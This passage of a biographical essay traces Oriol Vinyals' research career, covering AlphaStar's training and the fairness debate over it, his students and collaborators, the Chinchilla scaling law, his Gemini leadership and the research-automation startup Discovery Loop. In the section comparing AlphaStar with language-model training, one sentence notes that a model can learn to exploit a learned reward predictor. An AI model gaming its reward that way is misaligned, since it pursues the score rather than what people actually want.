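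Flamingo, from 2022, took the approach much further, with 80 billion parameters and training on web pages that mix images and text. Given 32 examples or fewer, it beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 tasks. Vinyals is one of 27 authors, near the end of the list. Flamingo owes its general method more to GPT-3 than to Matching Networks, but Vinyals and DeepMind clearly pursued the same question in both Matching Networks and Flamingo. Theorists still connect in-context learning to meta-learning, and the subtitle of *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes the paper as a theory of meta-learning.

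### Why StarCraft is hard

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command hundreds of units. Players see only what their own units can see. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible choices at every step, and that a ten-minute match takes thousands of actions. Good strategies also beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so learning to beat one opponent may make an agent worse against another.

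All this makes StarCraft hard to learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for good results. An agent that fights well with ground troops will lose more often if it tries a few aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It would have to take thousands of correct actions in a row by chance to find out that aircraft are worth building.

In 2017 DeepMind and Blizzard, which makes StarCraft II, released an interface that lets programs play the game. Vinyals is again first author of the paper on it, *StarCraft II* (2017). Research environments for the original StarCraft already existed, but this one had Blizzard's support and came with recordings of human matches. DeepMind's learning agents made no significant progress on the full game at that point. Outside researchers soon tried their own agents, as in *Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic Agent for Starcraft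 II* (2018).

### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar's training began with imitation. Its network learned to predict a human player's next action from 971,000 recorded matches by players in the top 22%, and then from 16,000 games won by much stronger players. This agent ranked above 84% of human players without any reinforcement learning.

The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, in which the match reward depended only on the result. To keep the agent close to human play, they also penalized it when its choices drifted too far from those of the imitation agent, and sometimes rewarded it for following the opening moves of a human game. The ratings below come from smaller experiments with one map and one of the game's three races, or factions. A program that does nothing has a rating of 0.

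| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| The game's built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| The game's built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the imitation agent | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar would have played very poorly, at least with the amount of training it received. More surprisingly, adding reinforcement learning to imitation gained only 84 points until a penalty kept the agent close to the human play it had learned to imitate.

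The third ingredient was league training, which pits agents against a growing population of earlier agents and of opponents built to find their weaknesses. An agent that trains only against itself can cycle through the same strategies, forgetting how to beat those it no longer meets. The main agents played half their matches against past opponents, favouring those that still beat them most often. Each opponent's weight in this selection is (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating it and a larger p makes hard opponents more likely to be chosen. With p = 2 and winning chances of 90%, 50% and 20%, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent would play the hardest opponent 71% of the time and the easiest about 1%.

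Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find flaws in the main agents or in the whole league. In the smaller experiments, adding them raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

The final agents played 90 ranked games online under anonymous accounts and won 61. They reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, placing above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. These results are strong evidence of skill against opponents who did not know what they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues note that the results do not show how AlphaStar would perform against someone who could study it and play it repeatedly.

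AlphaStar drew on several earlier ideas. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had also begun by imitating human games, and training against all of one's past opponents goes back to a method from 1951. AlphaStar selects units with a pointer network, which came from Vinyals's own work in 2015. In a test of imitation agents against the elite built-in opponent, adding the pointer network raised the win rate from 7% to 36%, and further changes, including a Transformer, raised it to 87%. The paper lists twenty equal contributors and names Vinyals and David Silver as the team's leaders, which gives a firmer basis for crediting him than most of his joint work does.

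### Speed and camera

In December 2018 an earlier version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each, and DeepMind (2019) made the matches public in January. Many players called the contest unfair. The agent could see everything visible on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera, and it could act in very fast, precise bursts. It also played only one race on one map, and TLO was not playing his usual race. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to use a camera.

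The version of AlphaStar in the 2019 paper had a camera and a limit of 22 actions in any five seconds. Playing the Protoss race, it averaged 187 effective actions a minute, slightly more than its human opponents' 165, but its peak of 587 was well below their 1,814. Wünsch said its control no longer felt superhuman, though he co-authored the paper, so his assessment isn't independent. AlphaStar also kept small advantages, such as being able to select units anywhere on the map.

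DeepMind's tests suggest the complaint about the camera was better founded than the complaint about speed. Imitation agents beat the elite built-in opponent in 96% of games without the camera restriction and 87% with it. Removing the speed limit during training lowered the rating from 1,540 to 1,392, perhaps because agents focused on quick skirmishes and neglected strategy. But these tests were against other programs, and inhuman speed could still matter a great deal against people. The January result was therefore weak evidence about strategy, and the later result was much better evidence.

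### What researchers did with it

Researchers have used the environment more widely than the agent. In 2019, Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge on the environment. It assigns a separate agent to each unit in a small battle, and it became a standard test of cooperation. It needs far less computing power than a full match, which is surely part of its appeal.

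Few groups had the resources to reproduce AlphaStar. In 2020 a Chinese team presented SCC, which beat Grandmaster players with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation, showing that the approach worked outside DeepMind. DI-star, an open-source project, later released code and a trained agent. Smaller attempts include *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021).

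Vinyals and his colleagues returned to StarCraft with AlphaStar Unplugged (2023), a benchmark for training agents only on recorded matches. Using only recordings made the problem more affordable and closer to situations, such as robotics, where trial and error is expensive. The best agents won 90% of their games against AlphaStar's original imitation agent. Vinyals had discussed an earlier version of the benchmark in TWIML AI's *Deep Learning, Transformers, and the Consequences of Scale with Oriol Vinyals*.

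More recently, researchers have had language models play StarCraft II. TextStarCraft II (2023) describes the match in words and turns the model's broad orders into game actions. SC2Arena (2025) adds support for all three races and finer control. These projects use StarCraft to test planning. They take little from AlphaStar's method, since the language models already learned most of what they know from text.

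### The resemblance to language-model training

Companies train a chatbot by first having a network predict human text, then improving it with reinforcement learning, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. AlphaStar went through the same steps with game moves. The 2019 paper compares how AlphaStar chooses an action, piece by piece, to how a language model chooses words. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (2019), an early outside commentary, described the agent as essentially a set of sequence models.

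AlphaStar played a smaller role in this history than the resemblance suggests. Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents from human preferences in 2017, and a 2018 paper by Borja Ibarz and others combined preferences with human demonstrations. Vinyals and colleagues cite both as related work. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used the penalty in 2017 to fine-tune a network that writes melodies, and OpenAI cited their work in its first paper on tuning language models to human preferences. That paper appeared in September 2019, a month before the full account of AlphaStar but after the announcement in January.

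The rewards also differ. AlphaStar's reward depended only on whether it won, while early chatbot training relied on a second network's prediction of what people would like, which a model can learn to exploit. Newer reasoning models are closer to AlphaStar because they are rewarded for correct answers in mathematics or working code. Vinyals had therefore led a very large project of this kind before the approach became normal for language models, and that experience was probably useful when he worked on Gemini.

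## The people he trained and the teams he led

Vinyals has spent his career in industry, so he has no list of doctoral students like a professor's. Formal supervision is the best evidence that he trained someone, because universities and doctoral programmes record it. An internship that led to a joint paper is weaker evidence, since companies seldom publish who supervised an intern. A shared author list or team shows only that two people worked on the same project.

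Internships were part of Vinyals's own training. He told the interviewer David Beyer that meeting and working with Geoffrey Hinton while interning at Google during his PhD sparked his interest in deep learning.

### Formal supervision

Vinyals's only doctoral student on record is Karsten Roth. According to EML Munich's *Karsten Roth*, he did his PhD through ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories, and Vinyals and the Munich professor Zeynep Akata jointly supervised him. Roth wrote at least four papers with both of them.

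One of these, *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (2024), returns to distillation. Roth, Lukas Thede and their co-authors compared pairs of image classifiers from public collections. In almost every pair, even the weaker model had learned something that the other had missed. Ordinary distillation passed this on poorly, because a strong student lost some of what it had already learned when it copied a weaker teacher. The team instead had the student copy the teacher only on images where the teacher gave the right answer a higher probability, and keep to its own earlier answers on the rest. With this change, the student could learn from nearly any teacher. The paper usefully extends the 2015 method, though Roth and Thede are the joint first authors and probably did most of the work.

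Roth joined Google DeepMind in Switzerland in August 2025. When announcing the move, he thanked Akata and Vinyals for their guidance and support and for "defining research years". This is a first-hand account, but new PhDs nearly always thank their supervisors, and Roth doesn't describe how Vinyals worked with him. Similar accounts from people who worked under Vinyals on AlphaStar or Gemini are hard to find.

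### Interns and junior co-authors

Wojciech Zaremba is probably the best known of the students who wrote papers with Vinyals. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) showed how to make dropout work in LSTMs. Dropout randomly blanks out parts of a network during training so that it doesn't just memorize its data. It had worked badly in LSTMs because it damaged the memory they carry from one word to the next. The team preserved that memory by applying dropout only to the connections between layers. On a standard set of English text, this lowered the model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing among at each step, from 114.5 to 78.4. Another group had found the same method independently.

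Zaremba was a doctoral student at New York University and did this work at Google Brain, according to a footnote. The footnote doesn't name a mentor, and his thesis advisers were Yann LeCun and Rob Fergus. He still works at OpenAI, which he and Sutskever founded with others the next year, so if anyone at Google shaped his career, it was more likely Sutskever than Vinyals.

Samuel Bowman came to Google from Stanford. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) describes a language model that represents each sentence as a point in a space, so that moving gradually from one point to another produces readable English along the way. The model was slightly worse than an ordinary one at predicting text. Bowman and Luke Vilnis were equal first authors, and all six authors did the work at Google. Vinyals was one of four Google Brain researchers on the paper,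 any of whom could have been Bowman's host. Bowman later became a professor at New York University and now works on AI safety at Anthropic.

Chiyuan Zhang came to Google Brain from MIT as an intern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave training images random labels and found that standard networks could still memorize them. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels. This was a problem for the usual theories of why networks do well on new data, because they relied on limits to what a network could memorize. The four authors after Zhang are listed alphabetically, so Vinyals's place at the end doesn't suggest seniority. By then Vinyals was at DeepMind, while Samy Bengio and Moritz Hardt were at Google Brain with Zhang. Zhang later became a research scientist at Google.

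William Chan was a student at Carnegie Mellon. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) used sequence-to-sequence learning to turn speech directly into letters. With a separate language model, the network got 10.3% of words wrong, compared with 8.0% for Google's best system, which had several separately trained parts. Chan and colleagues (2016) note in slides on the system that they did the work at Google Brain. Chan then became a researcher at Google and later co-founded Ideogram, which makes image generators.

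Vinyals worked most closely with Meire Fortunato, then a mathematician at Berkeley and his equal contributor on pointer networks. In *Pointer Networks*, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) tested networks on finding the outline of a set of 50 points. The pointer network got the exact answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 1.9% for a plain sequence-to-sequence model. Fortunato has been at DeepMind since 2016, according to Khipu's *Meire Fortunato*, so she arrived at about the same time as Vinyals. Google Research's *Meire Fortunato* describes her as a staff research scientist there and a co-first author of GraphCast, an AI weather forecaster. Vinyals may have taught her a good deal, but since they contributed equally, they may just as well have worked as colleagues.

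None of these papers names Vinyals as a mentor. He was evidently good at choosing collaborators, or Google was good at choosing interns.

### Colleagues who founded companies

Four of the twelve founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, co-wrote the 2019 AlphaStar paper: Igor Babuschkin, Manuel Kroiss, Toby Pohlen and Yuhuai Wu. Arthur Mensch and Laurent Sifre, who co-founded the French companies Mistral and H Company respectively, co-wrote DeepMind's Chinchilla paper on language models. Sifre had also worked on AlphaStar. Vinyals co-wrote both papers, so one could trace a line from him to all six founders.

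Vinyals should not get sole credit for AlphaStar, xAI or Mistral. The AlphaStar paper had 42 authors, and he led the project with David Silver. Babuschkin also worked at OpenAI before he helped found xAI, and Wu came to xAI from Google, where he had worked on mathematical reasoning. Mensch's two co-founders at Mistral had trained at Meta.

People also left teams that Vinyals did not lead. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) cites the research firm Zeki Data, which counts 13 AlphaFold authors who have left DeepMind. Of everyone who left the laboratory's research and advanced engineering jobs in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki estimates that DeepMind made 49% of hires for such jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23. A laboratory that hired so many of the region's strongest researchers would have produced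 founders no matter who led its projects.

The projects themselves surely helped. In 2019, few places let researchers train agents for weeks on huge numbers of chips, and investors later paid a great deal for that kind of experience. Vinyals deserves some credit for helping to set up and lead such a project, even if he didn't personally teach anyone on it.

### Chinchilla

With a fixed amount of computation, a laboratory can train a large language model on less text or a smaller one on more. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out the best balance in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper. They trained more than 400 models and fitted several curves to the results. One gives the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

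$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters (mostly weights), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget C a larger N means a smaller D. The loss is then lowest when

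$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Because α and β are similar, both exponents are close to one half, so model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the computation, a laboratory should make the model about 10 times larger and train it on about 10 times as much text. An influential OpenAI paper from 2020 had implied a model 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much text. Researchers at Epoch AI later found a mistake in DeepMind's fit, but their corrected version supported the same conclusion.

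Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size. The table includes a later Meta model for comparison. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
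| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 66.6% |

Chinchilla also beat a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on most of the tests they shared. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but companies soon used far more. The rule minimizes the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, but companies with many users also have to consider the cost of running the model, which is lower for smaller models. Llama 3 8B took roughly a fifth more computation to train than Chinchilla and did about as well on MMLU with a ninth of the parameters, although better training data probably helped too. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, which complicates the formula further. Chinchilla's most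 durable finding is that the large models of 2020 and 2021 were trained on far too little text.

Vinyals is 21st of the 22 authors, and the paper lists Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud, Mensch and Sifre as equal contributors. A place near the end of the list fits a senior adviser, and Vinyals was a leader of DeepMind's Deep Learning group, but calling the result his would overstate his role.

### Leading Gemini

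Google's first technical report on Gemini, from December 2023, lists Jeff Dean and Vinyals as the overall technical leads. Many other people led parts of the work, such as data, safety and infrastructure. Noam Shazeer joined Dean and Vinyals as a technical lead in 2024, when he returned to Google from Character.AI, the chatbot company he had co-founded.

It isn't clear how long Vinyals co-led Gemini. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* says he did so until he left, while iSabadell.cat says that was an earlier job and his last was vice-president of research and head of the Deep Learning team in London. On the day of the departures, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and DeepMind's, Demis Hassabis, wrote memos to staff, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai praised Dean and Ghemawat by name, but neither he nor Hassabis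 mentioned Vinyals or Le. Perhaps Vinyals had already stepped back from Gemini, or Pichai wanted to keep the message short.

Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025 and led OpenAI to declare an internal emergency, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). But Google missed its June 2026 deadline for Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had announced in May, and still had not released the model when Vinyals left in August. At that point, its strongest released model trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

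Google recovered in the autumn. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The lead was short-lived, at least on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the index in November and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it, which puts Gemini 4 third at best.

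Vinyals may share the blame for the lag, since he was a technical lead when it began or shortly before, but Pichai, Hassabis, DeepMind's chief technology officer Koray Kavukcuoglu and the other technical leads also had a say in Gemini's direction. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had not given coding enough priority. One dated the mistakes to the summer of 2025, when the company was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT. Those sound partly like business decisions, and the engineers did not say who made them. Staff also described burnout, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* partly attributes the delay to low morale.

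The timing of the recovery doesn't count against him either. Gemini 4 was already in training when he left, so the released model reflects at least some of his team's choices. But Kavukcuoglu's team finished it, and more computing power can improve a new release whoever is in charge. Without an account of who made which decisions, the rankings are almost useless as a measure of any one leader.

### Other builders of language models

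Shazeer's contribution is clearest in the design of the models. He co-authored the Transformer paper, led work on layers that send each token to a few specialized parts of a network, and devised a form of attention that makes long answers faster to generate. Engineers still use these ideas or close variants.

Dean has mostly worked on the infrastructure that makes large models possible. He and Ghemawat designed systems that spread a computation over thousands of machines, and he later helped lead TensorFlow and Google's AI chip programme. He also co-founded Google Brain, where Vinyals and many others did their early work on deep learning.

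Sutskever is best known for his confidence in scaling up neural networks. He co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that convinced many researchers that large neural networks worked, and then co-wrote the 2014 translation paper. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he backed the same approach with the GPT models.

Vinyals often adapted methods that worked on one kind of problem to another, such as image captioning, geometry or StarCraft. Later he spent much of his time directing large teams, which leaves little public record. It is hard to credit him with a specific part of modern language models other than distillation, for which he shares credit with Hinton and Dean.

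These careers overlap too much to separate cleanly. Discovery Loop, the company Vinyals co-founded, lists sequence-to-sequence models, distillation, AlphaStar, AlphaFold and Gemini on its website as work its four founders pioneered or led "between us", without dividing the credit among them.

### Discovery Loop

In his farewell message, which iSabadell.cat translated into Catalan, Vinyals recalled that a quick email exchange with Dean had brought him to Google 13 years earlier, and said Dean was now challenging him to take the next step. Dean is the new company's chief executive. All four founders had worked together for at least 14 years, according to Dean's announcement, which Jacobs and Dean reproduce for the investment firm Radical Ventures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that Vinyals has also joined a venture fund started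 by LeCun.

Discovery Loop plans to automate the cycle in which a researcher proposes an experiment, runs it, studies the result and tries again. AI agents would run thousands of experiments in parallel. The company is starting with machine learning research, partly because it can apply any improvement to its own models and software straight away. It hopes to move on to other areas where a computer can measure whether an experiment succeeded, such as medicine and solar energy. Anthropic and OpenAI are also trying to automate research, so the idea isn't unique to the company.

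By 2 December 2026 the company had 43 people and had built its own systems for storing files, tracking changes to code and scheduling work on its machines. Dean reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops but doesn't say how many improved anything. He estimates that his staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but doesn't explain how he measured this. The company has shared early results with a small group of other companies, but Dean announced no public model, paper or product.
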